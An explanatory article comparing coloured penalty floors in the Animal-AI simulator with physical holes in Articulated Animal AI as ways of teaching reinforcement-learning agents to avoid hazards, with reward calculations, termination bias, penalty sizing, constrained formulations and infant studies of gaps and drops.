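# Penalty Floors and Physical Holes: Two Ways to Teach Embodied Agents to Avoid Hazards

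## What are penalty floors and physical hazards, and where does the comparison come from?

Penalty floors and physical hazards are two ways to add danger to an artificial agent's training environment. A penalty floor is a marked area, usually a coloured patch of ground, that lowers the agent's score when touched but doesn't affect its body. A physical hazard hinders the agent through the environment's physics. If the agent falls into a hole, for example, it can no longer reach what it was heading for. The hole is a hazard whether or not designers also penalize the fall.

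Penalty floors and physical hazards both belong to research on embodied agents, which are programs that control a robotic or simulated body. The comparison comes from two simulators modelled on the animal-behaviour laboratory. Animal-AI, released in 2019, has penalty floors. Articulated Animal AI, released in 2024, instead has holes in the ground, which its designers called more realistic.

### Learning from reward

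Most agents in this line of work learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, gets a number back after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. For example, *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) includes the settings for a very simple practice arena. The agent, a ball, starts near one end. A green sphere representing food lies 30 units further up, and a wall nine units wide stands at a random spot across the arena. The agent has 250 time steps to reach the food.

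At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the data from its sensors. Here that is a colour image from a forward-facing camera, plus the agent's own speed. The experimenter sets the image size, from 4 × 4 to 512 × 512 pixels. The agent has no map. Its action is to push forward, push backward or do neither, while turning six degrees left, six degrees right or not at all, which makes nine possible actions. The policy is the rule that picks an action from an observation. In practice it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each of the nine actions. At the start of training these probabilities are close to arbitrary, so the ball wanders.

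After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In this arena, each step subtracts 1/250, or 0.004, and touching the food adds 2. An episode is one attempt, from the agent's placement in the arena to success, failure or the time limit. An episode terminates when it ends before the time limit, and the agent can then neither gain nor lose any more reward. Touching the green sphere terminates the episode.

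The return is the total reward over the episode. An agent that touches the food on step 100 has paid 0.4 in step costs and finishes with 1.6. An agent that never finds it finishes with −1. Training algorithms usually aim at a slightly different total, in which later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, so the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on. Beyret and colleagues set γ to 0.99 when they trained their own example agents. That looks close to 1, but 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.37, so food worth 2 and a hundred steps away counts for only about 0.73 at the outset. The discount applies in training only. For the competition that went with Animal-AI, Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, used the plain total, and an agent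 passed a test if that total ended above a threshold, the pass mark, which they had chosen for the test.

Suppose there is a red patch on the floor between the ball and the food, and touching it gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Nobody tells the agent this rule. Early in training the ball rolls onto the patch by accident, say on step 40, and the episode ends with a return of −1.16. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led there slightly less probable when the camera shows a similar view. After enough of these accidents, the ball steers around the patch. The agent learns this only from the link between what the camera showed and the reward that followed. If a hole with no penalty replaces the patch, the agent no longer receives the −1, and the ball falls out of reach of the food.

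### Animal-AI and its coloured floors

Beyret and colleagues built Animal-AI because they doubted that success in games showed much understanding. Researchers usually trained an agent on one set of tasks and tested it on nearly identical ones. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds through experiments, tend to care about what an animal does the first time it encounters an apparatus, and they try to rule out simpler explanations for its success. Animal-AI was meant to test machines in the same way. Entrants to its 2019 competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, could train their agents in any arenas they liked, but the 300 tests (each in three variants) stayed hidden until the end. The tests fall into ten categories. The fourth is avoidance, the ability to "detect and avoid negative stimuli", which Beyret and colleagues think all organisms need and consider a prerequisite for the harder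 tests.

The arena is a square of 40 by 40 units with a tiled floor and a wooden fence around it. The agent is a sphere of diameter 1 that can roll up a ramp but cannot jump. Unity, a commercial game engine, simulates gravity, friction and collisions. Beyret and colleagues chose a simple body because when an agent with a complicated one fails a test, it is hard to tell whether it chose the wrong action or failed to carry out the right one.

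Food comes as spheres with a diameter d between 1 and 5. A green sphere is worth d and ends the episode. A gold sphere is also worth d, but it ends the episode only if it is the last gold one and there is no green one in the arena. A red sphere is bad food, worth −d, and ends the episode. The agent also loses 1/T at each step, where T is the time limit in steps, so an agent that does nothing ends on −1. If the experimenter sets T to 0, there is no time limit and no deduction. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same simulator, explains the deduction as a stand-in for hunger, since laboratories often withhold food before an experiment so that the animal hurries to get some.

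The penalty floors come in two colours. A death zone is a red rectangle on the ground, between 1 and 40 units along each side. Touching it brings a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and the size of the zone makes no difference to the penalty. A hot zone is orange, comes in the same range of sizes, and does not end the episode. It brings a reward of

min(−10/T, −0.00001)

for each step the agent spends on it, that is, whichever of the two numbers is lower. The second number matters only when an episode has no time limit or runs past a million steps, so for practical purposes the rule is −10/T per step. In the 250-step arena above, that comes to 0.04 a step. An agent that stays on the orange for 25 steps, a tenth of the episode, loses as much as one touch of red would have cost it.

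Published accounts disagree about how fast reward falls in the hot zone. Voudouris and colleagues write that it falls ten times faster there than with time alone, which matches the 2019 formula if the 10/T replaces the ordinary step penalty. Beyret and colleagues do not say whether it replaces that penalty or is added to it, but the difference is small (ten times the ordinary rate or eleven). Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), who put language models in control of the Animal-AI agent in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, write that a hot zone only doubles the step penalty. The tenfold figure is safer, since it appears in both of the papers that document the simulator itself.

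Both floors are modeled on features of animal experiments. Beyret and colleagues explain that these experiments often contain traps or holes that stop the animal from finishing and so end the trial, and that the death zone is "meant to reproduce the traps and holes of the animal experiments". They also suggest using red zones to represent no-go areas like those in elevated mazes, citing work on the elevated plus-maze, a raised apparatus with open and closed arms that psychologists use to measure anxiety in rats. The hot zone is modeled on the electrified floor, which punishes the animal but lets the trial continue.

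The hole came first, and the red floor was a substitute for it from the beginning. Like the hole, the red floor ends the trial, but it adds a fixed penalty and has no drop. Beyret and colleagues do not explain the substitution. It seems slightly at odds with their own rule that the physics should be realistic, including gravity, though a flat rectangle is presumably much easier to place and resize than a pit.

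Animal-AI also has a kind of drop. When testing which of two options an animal prefers, an experimenter can stop the trial once the animal has chosen. The simulator does not allow this, so Crosby and colleagues used blue platforms, which the agent can roll off but cannot climb back onto. An agent that rolls off on the wrong side can no longer reach the food on the other side, but it receives no penalty for the mistake. This makes the drop a mild physical hazard. An experimenter could also combine both kinds of hazard by placing a red zone at the foot of the platform, so the two kinds do not correspond neatly to the two simulators.

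The coloured floors have changed little since. In the version that Voudouris and colleagues describe, the zones are translucent blocks that the agent and other objects can pass through; in earlier versions they were flat on the ground. If a red and an orange zone overlap, the red one takes precedence. Entering the death zone still gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Developers still maintain Animal-AI, whose Python package has reached version 6.2.0 and now supports several agents in one arena.

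### Articulated Animal AI and its holes

In *Articulated Animal AI*, Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024) call the original ball-shaped agent "rudimentary and unrealistic" and argue that it keeps researchers from studying any ability that depends on movement. They also object that researchers had to design their own training tasks and had to position the objects by hand, since hand-placed objects can lead an agent to memorise layouts.

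Their replacement is a soft-bodied creature with a head and four legs. Each leg has a thigh and a lower segment, giving the body eight joints. Every joint can swing 90 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to either side. The head has half the mass of a leg segment, because a heavier one would drag along the ground. The agent sees through a camera or through raycasts, which are lines the simulator projects from the eye to detect what lies in each direction. By default, it also senses the angles of its joints. Its actions set a target angle or a target speed for each joint. This agent has to learn to walk, whereas the ball could simply choose "forward", so Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz added an easy introductory level with food straight ahead. They recommend episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

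The test bench has twelve levels, L0 to L11. Ten keep the categories of the 2019 competition, and the other two are an introductory level and a rough-terrain level that tests body awareness. Each level has a difficulty setting from 0 to 10, and the simulator generates the layout at random from a seed, a number that other researchers can use to reproduce the same arena.

L4 is the avoidance level. Its stated aim is almost word for word the same as in 2019, but it uses holes in the ground instead of a coloured floor. The level starts with two holes, which grow as the difficulty rises, and a third appears above difficulty 5. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz justify the switch in one sentence, which notes that the earlier work used floor pads with negative reward and asserts that "holes provide a more realistic challenge".

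They offer no further argument and don't define "realistic", which could mean natural terrain, the animal laboratory, or the physics of a body with legs. They also don't mention that Beyret and colleagues introduced the red floor as a stand-in for holes, which would have been the obvious point in their favour.

Holes also appear elsewhere in the test bench. L8 tests whether the agent remembers food that has gone out of sight. The food moves behind a wall, where a barrier separates it from a hole, so a wrong guess can end in a fall. In L10, a trench lies between the agent and the food, and the agent has to push over a plank and walk across it. The trench is wider at higher difficulties. It is both a danger to avoid and an obstacle to cross, which a death zone can be only if the designers also provide a way over it.

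The consequences of a fall are less clear. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz do not include falling in their list of the simulator's rewards. Green food is worth its size, yellow food is worth half its size, and hitting a wall brings −1. The simulator also applies a term of 0.5 divided by the maximum number of steps on every step, and a second term of the same size while the head is on the ground. Both terms appear in the paper as positive numbers, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the second is supposed to discourage the agent from dragging its head and a bonus would encourage it. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz also do not say whether a fall ends the episode, how deep the holes are, or whether a four-legged agent could climb out of one. Anyone training an agent on L4 would have to find those answers in the source code, which is public.

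The simulator also comes with a training schedule, and this affects how much practice an agent gets with holes. For each combination of level and difficulty, the program tracks the agent's rewards over ten episodes and computes

z = σ / (|μ| + 10⁻⁷)

where μ is their average and σ measures how much they varied. The chance that a combination comes up next is proportional to z plus a constant c. The idea is to concentrate on tasks where performance is in flux, either because the agent is learning them or because it is forgetting them. A combination on which the agent scores the same every time has a z of zero, and it comes up only as often as c allows. That is sensible for a level the agent has mastered. It would equally apply to an agent that walks into a hole in every episode and gets the same return each time.

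It is not known whether any agent has learned to avoid these holes. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz present the simulator without results from a trained agent on any level, including L4. Their eight-page paper went to a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and they posted it in October 2024. They set aside some test seeds for future evaluations and perhaps a competition. Searches by title and author have found no later paper, review or results.

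Even a good score on L4 would be hard to compare with one from Animal-AI, because the new simulator has a different hazard, body, reward scheme and episode length. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz describe no version of L4 with a penalty floor. To isolate the effect of the hole, someone would have to train the same four-legged agent with a hole and with a penalty floor.

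## What does each kind of hazard tell a learning agent?

A hazard can affect learning only by changing the observations, rewards, or end-of-episode signal that the training algorithm receives. Its effect therefore depends on what reward the agent gets on contact, whether contact ends the episode, how contact changes what the body can do next, and what the hazard looks like before contact.

| Hazard | Reward on contact | Ends the episode? | Effect on later movement | Appearance |
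|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death zone | −1 | Yes | None | Red area |
| Hot zone | −10/T per step | No | None | Orange area |
| Edge of a blue platform | 0 | No | Agent cannot climb back | Blue surface with a drop |
| Hole in Articulated Animal AI | None in the published list | Unclear | Agent probably stuck | Gap in the ground |

A single expression covers the first three. Let V be the return the agent can expect if it stays clear of the hazard, c the reward on contact, and V′ the return it can expect from wherever the hazard leaves it. Let e be 1 if contact ends the episode and 0 if it doesn't. Touching the hazard then costs the agent

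V − [c + (1 − e)γV′]

where γ is the discount factor. For a death zone, c is −1 and e is 1, so the cost is V + 1. For a hole that ends the episode and carries no penalty, c is 0 and e is 1, and only V remains. The agent loses whatever it would have gone on to earn, and nothing else.

This makes the reward lost in a fall depend on how capable the agent already is. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which describes software for simulating animal bodies, includes a running task of this kind. The simulated animal earns 1 per step at the target speed and less the further it strays from it, down to 0 at a standstill. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops too low or tilts more than 60 degrees. The reward includes no penalty for falling. A perfect runner that falls at step 500 loses 1,500 in future reward (before any discounting), while an animal that cannot yet run loses nothing,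 because standing still also earns 0.

### Why an agent might jump into a hole

V can also be negative, and then falling is a gain. Animal-AI's step cost makes this easy to arrange.

Take an arena with food worth 1 and ignore discounting for now. The agent reaches the food halfway through the episode with probability p, and otherwise runs out of time. Success gives 1 minus half an episode of step costs, or 0.5. Failure gives −1. On average, carrying on is worth

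0.5p − (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1.

If there is an unpenalised hole next to the starting point and a fall ends the episode, an agent that jumps in at once finishes with a return of about 0, because it loses reward for only a step or two. When p is below 2/3, that is better than the average return from carrying on. Even an agent that finds the food six times out of ten averages −0.1, so it would do better by jumping in.

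A beginner finds the food far less often than that, so the incentive to jump is strongest at the start of training. The incentive could also be self-sustaining, because an agent that has learned to jump stops visiting the rest of the arena and so gets little of the practice that would raise p.

If a death zone replaces the hole, an agent that touches it immediately scores about −1. An agent that carries on can't score below −1, and does better on average if it has any chance of finding food. The same is true of a hole that traps the agent while the clock runs, since an agent that falls in also ends on −1.

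The death zone's penalty of 1 equals the most reward an agent can lose to time in one episode. In an arena without other penalties, it is therefore the smallest fixed penalty that removes the incentive for every value of p. Beyret and colleagues don't give this as a reason for choosing it, and it may be a coincidence.

Larger food makes jumping into the hole less tempting. With food of size d, the break-even probability is 1/(d + 0.5), which is 0.4 for food worth 2 and about 0.18 for food worth 5, the largest in the simulator. Discounting makes the jump more tempting. With a 250-step limit and the discount factor of 0.99 that Beyret and colleagues used for their own agents, food worth 1 at step 125 is worth only about 0.29 at the start, and the discounted step penalties up to that point also total about 0.29. An agent that always found the food at that step would therefore gain almost nothing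 over one that jumped straight into the hole. A death zone is still a bad choice under these settings, because its penalty of 1 is immediate, while the penalties for a whole wasted episode total about 0.37 after discounting.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this incentive in AIμ, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and proved that for AIμ, dying is equivalent to entering an inescapable state where the reward is always 0. AIμ therefore avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative and some option has a value above zero, but seeks out such actions if rewards are always negative.

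Subtracting 1 from every reward on a scale of 0 to 1 is enough to turn the first kind of agent into the second. Adding or subtracting a constant leaves an agent's best policy unchanged only when every policy receives the same number of rewards. If an agent can die, the subtraction lowers the total reward of a long life more than that of a short one. Animal-AI's step penalty is a small subtraction of this sort. Because the food reward is still positive, whether jumping is best depends on a threshold on p.

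The problem also occurs in practical machine learning. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it "termination bias". In the systems the paper covers, an agent learns to imitate an expert, and its reward is the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1, so it is never positive. The agent may look for the fastest way to end the episode, whether or not that completes the task.

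*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for reward-learning and imitation algorithms, illustrates the issue with an environment that has only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. It should keep going in the version where every reward is +1 and end the episode in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in preference for short episodes does well on the second version and badly on the first, so a good score on only one of them proves little.

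An incentive to finish early can be useful when episodes usually end in success. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) keeps rewards negative in a task named Land for this reason. The incentive becomes a fault when failure also ends episodes, as falling into a hole does. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) offers one remedy that leaves the rewards unchanged. The training algorithm assigns a deliberately low value to what follows the end of an episode, so that the agent doesn't favor ending by default. In effect, this penalizes falling into a hole even though the environment's designers specified no penalty.

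### The same calculation for Articulated Animal AI

Articulated Animal AI has a different reward scheme, so an agent learns something different from its holes. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz's published reward list includes −1 for touching a wall and two terms of 0.5/maxsteps per step, where maxsteps is the time limit, but nothing for falling. The two per-step terms could be bonuses or penalties, so it's worth calculating the total reward both ways.

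As an example, suppose an agent in a 1,000-step episode is certain to reach green food worth 1 in 200 steps if it stays out of the hole. The paper gives no discount factor, so this example assumes 0.99. As printed, the two bonuses add up to 0.001 per step. At the start, the food is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the bonuses collected on the way add about 0.09. A fall that ends the episode therefore loses the agent about 0.22. Touching a wall carries a penalty of 1, so an agent that had to choose between bumping into a wall and walking into a hole should choose the hole.

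If the agent instead lies in the hole and keeps collecting bonuses until time runs out, it recovers about 0.10, so its net loss from the fall is only 0.12.

| Reading of the per-step terms | Cost of a fall that ends the episode | Cost of a fall that leaves the agent stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bonuses, and the agent collects both | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Both are costs, and the agent avoids one by keeping its head up | 0.09 | 0.14 |

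Which kind of hole is worse depends on whether two small reward terms are positive or negative. If they are positive, the agent loses more when a fall ends the episode than when it gets stuck. Negative terms reverse this, because a stuck agent keeps accumulating them. They also restore the incentive to jump, since an agent with less than about a 36% chance of finding the food would do better to fall into a hole that ends the episode.

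These figures are for an agent that can already reach the food. Before an agent learns to reach it, under the bonus reading, a fall that ends the episode reduces its total reward by 0.10, and a fall that leaves it stuck doesn't reduce the reward at all. A beginner therefore gets no reason to avoid holes that trap it, however often it falls in.

The reward an agent loses by falling into an unpenalised hole also depends on how far away the food is, even though the drop is the same. If the food is 20 steps away, a fall that ends the episode forfeits about 0.84 under the bonus reading, nearly four times as much as at 200 steps. A death zone adds the same −1 at any distance.

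The discount factor is the least certain part of this analysis. Without discounting, a fall that ends the episode would forfeit 1.2, more than the penalty for a wall contact, while an agent stuck in a hole with its bonuses would still lose only 0.2. The published source code might also contain a fall penalty that the paper leaves out, which would raise every figure here. Under the published rules, though, a fall is a weaker and less consistent signal than a wall contact, which is odd for a level about avoiding danger.

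### Tracing a fall back to its cause

An agent needs to know the size of a loss, but it also has to work out which of its earlier actions led to that loss. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it gets harder the longer the signal takes to arrive.

A death zone gives the agent −1 on the step when the ball touches the red area. An unpenalised hole that ends the episode does so promptly, but the reward on that step is the same as usual. A hole that traps the agent changes nothing at the moment of the fall. In Animal-AI, the agent would still receive −1/T on the next step. Its only loss is the food it can no longer reach, which it might otherwise have got perhaps a hundred steps later.

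Many training algorithms bridge such gaps with a second neural network, which estimates the return to expect from each observation. After every step, the algorithm nudges the old estimate towards a target,

y = r + γ · I · V̂

where r is the reward just received, V̂ is the network's estimate for the next observation, and I is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 if it hasn't. An unpenalised fall that ends the episode sets I to 0, and that zero is all the algorithm has to learn from. If the agent is stuck instead, I stays at 1. The network first has to learn that the view from inside a hole is worth very little, which takes many episodes of sitting in holes. Only then does its estimate drop as soon as the agent falls in.

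Running out of time also ends an episode, and a carelessly written program sets I to 0 then too, so the algorithm treats a time limit like a fall. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested keeping I at 1 on simulated walking bodies when only the time limit ended the episode. Results improved significantly, most of all for two stable bodies that usually last until the limit.

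The algorithm must also divide responsibility for a fall among the actions that came before it. Beyret and colleagues trained their example agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It compares each outcome with the network's prediction and uses the difference to adjust earlier actions. At their settings, the weight given to the difference is multiplied by about 0.94 for each step back, so an action 20 steps before the outcome gets 29% of it and an action 50 steps before gets 5%. That seems reasonable for a ball that rolls onto a red patch, since the mistake is usually recent.

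A four-legged body is a harder case because it might fall from choosing the wrong route a hundred steps earlier or from misplacing a foot five steps earlier. The algorithm can only tell these causes apart by averaging over many falls.

Robot designers can avoid this problem by giving the signal earlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to cross stepping stones and plank bridges, where a bad step means a real drop. The simulator casts a small grid of rays straight down from each foot. For every foot on the ground, the robot loses reward in proportion to the share of rays that land more than 10 centimetres below it. A foot in the middle of a stone incurs no penalty, and a foot half over the edge incurs about half the maximum. The penalty applies when the foot comes down, before the robot has lost its balance.

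In effect, Chen and colleagues put a penalty floor around every hole. They kept the physical holes because the robot has to cope with them, and added the artificial penalty because it is easier to learn from.

Unlike touching a death zone, falling doesn't end the episode immediately. Once the robot tilts more than 63 degrees, the episode has a 1% chance of ending at each step, which gives the robot a hundred steps on average to recover. This delays the signal but lets the robot practice regaining its balance.

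An agent can use what it learns from a fall only if it recognises the next hole in time, so appearance matters too. Penalty floors are easy to recognise. Animal-AI's death zone and bad food are both red by default, so an agent can do fairly well by avoiding anything red. Voudouris and colleagues explain that researchers can change these colours in the current version, which lets them check whether an agent has learned more than to avoid red. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz include a setting that randomises the colours of objects in a test. Recolouring removes most of what identifies a penalty floor, but a hole keeps its shape. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz don't mention this advantage of holes.

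But a hole can be hard to see. To a camera near the ground, a distant hole is a thin strip of missing floor. Raycasts may be worse, because in Animal-AI the rays fan out horizontally from the agent, and a level ray passes straight over a hole. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz don't say whether the rays in their simulator tilt downwards. If the rays are level, an agent that relies on them gets no warning and can't learn where the holes are by falling into them.

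### How large should the penalty be?

Adding a penalty solves some of these problems, but someone then has to choose its size. The agent ignores a penalty that is too small, and may not move at all if the penalty is too large.

The hot zone shows what a small penalty does. The penalty for each step on it is about ten times that for a step on ordinary floor, so an agent that maximises its return should walk across whenever the way round is more than about ten times as long as the way through. Crossing in that case isn't a failure to learn, because it gives the higher return.

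A penalty can also end up small by accident. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trains an agent to retreat from collapsing ground and gives a fall a weight of −4. The program multiplies all rewards by the length of a control step, 0.02 seconds, which would shrink the penalty to 0.08. The designers first divide the fall term by 0.02, so the agent receives the full penalty of 4.

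For the opposite problem, suppose the only route to the food runs beside a hazard. The agent is still clumsy and touches the hazard with probability q, a quarter of the way through the episode. Contact costs C and ends the episode. Otherwise the agent reaches food worth 1 at the halfway point. With Animal-AI's step cost and no discounting, making the attempt is worth

0.5(1 − q) − q(C + 0.25)

and standing still is worth −1. The attempt is the better choice as long as q is below 1.5/(C + 0.75). With a penalty of 1, the agent should try even if it fails 85% of the time. With a penalty of 4 the limit is about 32%, and with a penalty of 10 it is 14%. In that last case, an agent that slips one time in five does best to stay where it is until the clock runs out. It then never gets the practice that would make it less clumsy.

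Walking robots behave like this. Chen and colleagues found that a robot learning from scratch to cross stepping stones and balance beams tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. They call this timidity, and the ordinary reward for matching a commanded speed never overcame it. They fixed it with a bonus for moving forward at 30% to 150% of the commanded speed. The robot still earns the bonus if it slows down to place its feet, but not if it stops.

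*Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes a similar worry about ending episodes on contact. Training for walking robots traditionally ends an episode when the robot's body touches something it shouldn't. The designers dropped that rule for a pair of robots learning to carry an object past obstacles, because they expected it to make the policy too conservative. Their episodes end early if a robot tilts too far or sinks too low, and otherwise run until the robots reach their goal or run out of time.

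Reda and colleagues tested both extremes by training a two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every time step on which it had not fallen. The bonus works like a fall penalty because a fall forfeits all future bonuses. They repeated each experiment ten times and left the bonus out when scoring the results. A bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin. With no bonus, the walker learned to fall forward, which earned some reward for speed. With a bonus of 5, it balanced in place and never took a step.

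With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that falls loses up to 100 in future bonuses if the bonus is 1 per step, and up to 500 if it is 5. These losses are much larger than Animal-AI's penalty of −1, but the task's rewards are also much larger, and only the ratio between the penalty and everything else the agent can earn matters.

Published penalties are hard to compare. *MPC-Injection* (2026) gives the end of an episode a weight of −10 for a four-legged robot. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies learning with a controller that steps in to prevent falls, the reward attached to physical failure differs even in sign across three simulated bodies. One loses 1 on the final step, the four-legged Go1 gets 0, and the third still collects its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus some small costs, on the step when it fails.

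### Setting a limit instead of a price

Designers can avoid choosing a penalty by keeping danger out of the reward altogether. In a constrained formulation, the agent collects rewards as usual, and a separate count, the cost, records its contacts with hazards. The aim is to find the policy π that

maximises J(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ l

where J is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost, and l is a limit that the designers choose. With several hazards, each can have its own cost and limit. OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, uses this formulation.

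In the first example above, suppose each fall has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05. An agent that jumps into the hole in every episode has a cost of about 1, far over the limit, so the limit rules out this behavior whatever the value of p. The designers decide how many falls they can accept, here about five in a hundred episodes, instead of how much food a fall is worth. *SafeExplorer* uses these settings for the two constrained methods it includes for comparison, with no cost for running out of time.

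The standard definition discounts costs just as it discounts rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts as only 0.049, so a policy that fell at that step in every episode would stay within the limit. Counting falls without discounting them avoids this problem.

A common way to solve the constrained problem is to bring back the penalty by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward. During training, the algorithm raises the multiple while the agent is over the limit and lowers it when the agent is safely under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty size in advance. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which concerns a four-legged robot with an arm, notes that training can become unstable with this method and that each constraint typically needs its own network to estimate future costs.

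The lunar project uses a simpler technique, constraints as terminations. When the robot breaks a constraint, the algorithm treats the episode as having ended with some probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation. It multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ. For the worst violations, such as tipping over by more than 90 degrees, δ is 1 and the robot gets no further reward.

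This turns every constraint into an unpenalised hole, with the same incentive to jump in. Suppose the robot earns 1 for its task on some step but loses 3 for using too much power, a total of −2. If it also breaks a speed limit and δ is 0.5, the total rises to −1, so the robot is better off breaking the limit. The danger is greatest when violations coincide with high power use, which they often do because fast and forceful movements use a lot of power.

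The designers make every reward zero or higher. They replace the penalty for using power with a bonus that is largest when the robot uses none and shrinks towards zero as it uses more. Losing a share of the reward can then never benefit the robot. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent avoids death under this same condition. The robot will still accept an occasional violation of milder constraints, where δ stays below 1, if the task reward is high enough.

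Animal-AI already has the features needed for a similar fix. Voudouris and colleagues describe food that loses value over time, and setting the time limit to zero removes the step cost. The shrinking reward would still give an agent a reason to hurry, but if the food's value never fell below zero, the agent would have no reason to prefer an unpenalised hole.

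## Is a hole more realistic than a penalty floor?

A hole is more realistic than a penalty floor because its danger depends on the agent's body, and because the agent has to recognise it by its shape rather than by a warning colour. It is less clear that falling into holes is a realistic way to learn about them. Chicks and goats avoid large drops without any experience, and human infants don't seem to learn from their falls.

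Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz give no argument for their claim that holes are more realistic, so the case for holes below is mostly a reconstruction.

### A danger that needs no rule

A death zone is dangerous only because its designers wrote a rule for it, whereas a hole, like most real dangers, is dangerous without one. Gravity pulls the agent into the hole, and the agent can't reach the food from the bottom.

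Physics also covers cases that the designers never considered. Food can roll unharmed through one of the death zones that Voudouris and colleagues describe, but food that rolls into a hole is lost. A plank across the hole makes it safe to cross without anyone having to program an exception.

But an unpenalised fall is bad for the agent only because it misses out on the reward for food, and the designers chose that reward too. In effect, they have moved the label from the hazard to the food. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz also label their obstacles, since they penalise the agent for touching a wall, whereas a real wall only stops whatever walks into it.

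A simulated fall also lacks the main reason to avoid a real one, which is injury. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz describe no damage to the creature's body, so it presumably lands unhurt. A designer who wanted a more lifelike hole might add a penalty to represent injury.

### A danger that depends on the body

The case for holes is much stronger here. If one unit is a metre, a ball the size of Animal-AI's is a metre across. At 5 metres per second, it crosses a metre-wide hole in 0.2 seconds and drops about 20 centimetres on the way, so it may well bump over the far edge. At 2 metres per second, it drops 1.2 metres and ends up in the hole. A red patch of the same size would subtract 1 from the ball's reward at either speed.

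In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, measured how the danger of a gap depends on an infant's body and posture. She placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a real gap, 76 centimetres deep. An assistant varied the gap's width from 0 to 90 centimetres, parents coaxed the infants towards a toy, and an experimenter stayed alongside to catch them. Each infant faced the gap both sitting and crawling. The experimenter widened the gap by 6 centimetres after a success and narrowed it by 4 after repeated failures or refusals, until she found the widest gap that the infant could manage at least two times out of three.

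That limit averaged 26.6 centimetres for sitting, with individual limits from 20 to 32, and 10.1 centimetres for crawling, with individual limits from 2 to 18. Every infant could therefore manage a 19-centimetre gap when sitting, but none could when crawling.

Drops show the same dependence. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, tested 30 infants on a platform with an adjustable step down. The highest step they could manage averaged 12 centimetres for experienced 12-month-old crawlers, but only 5.4 centimetres for new walkers of the same age. For experienced 18-month-old walkers, it averaged 16.1 centimetres.

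Experienced infants also adjust when an experimenter adds weight to their bodies. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) describes toddlers who wore shoulder packs filled with either feathers or lead. The lead reduced the steepest slope they could walk down by 4 or 5 degrees, and the toddlers correctly treated as risky some slopes that had been safe with the feathers.

A penalty floor can reproduce very little of this. Leg length can matter, since a four-legged agent might step over a narrow red strip without touching it, but the agent's weight, grip and balance don't change the penalty for touching it. A hole is the better hazard for testing whether an agent has learned the limits of its own body.

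### How a hole looks from a distance

An agent can steer around a hole only if it sees the hole in time. Suppose its eye is at height h above level ground, and a hole of width w begins at distance d. For small angles measured in radians, the near edge appears about h/d below the horizon and the far edge about h/(d + w) below it. The hole fills the space between them, which is

h/d − h/(d + w) = hw / (d(d + w)).

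When the hole is much farther away than it is wide, this angle is close to hw/d². Doubling the distance then cuts the angle to about a quarter, whereas the angle of a wall only halves.

The table uses an eye height of 0.5, the height of the centre of Animal-AI's ball, and a hole one unit wide. It assumes that the camera's image covers 60 degrees from top to bottom, with every pixel covering an equal share of that angle.

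| Distance to the near edge | Angle the hole spans | Hole's height in a 64-pixel image | Hole's height in a 512-pixel image | Height of a one-unit wall in a 64-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6° | 4.9 pixels | 39 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 5 | 0.95° | 1.0 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.26° | 0.28 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.07° | 0.07 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

In a 64-pixel image, a hole five units away appears as a line one pixel thick, and at ten units it fills about a quarter of a pixel. Animal-AI's arena is 40 units across. The camera in Articulated Animal AI can be set as low as 8 pixels a side. At that setting, from the same eye height, the hole wouldn't fill a pixel until the agent was about 1.5 units away.

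Raising the difficulty on L4, the avoidance level, makes the holes larger, so they are harder to get around but also easier to see. From five units away, a hole four units wide spans about 2.5 degrees instead of 0.95.

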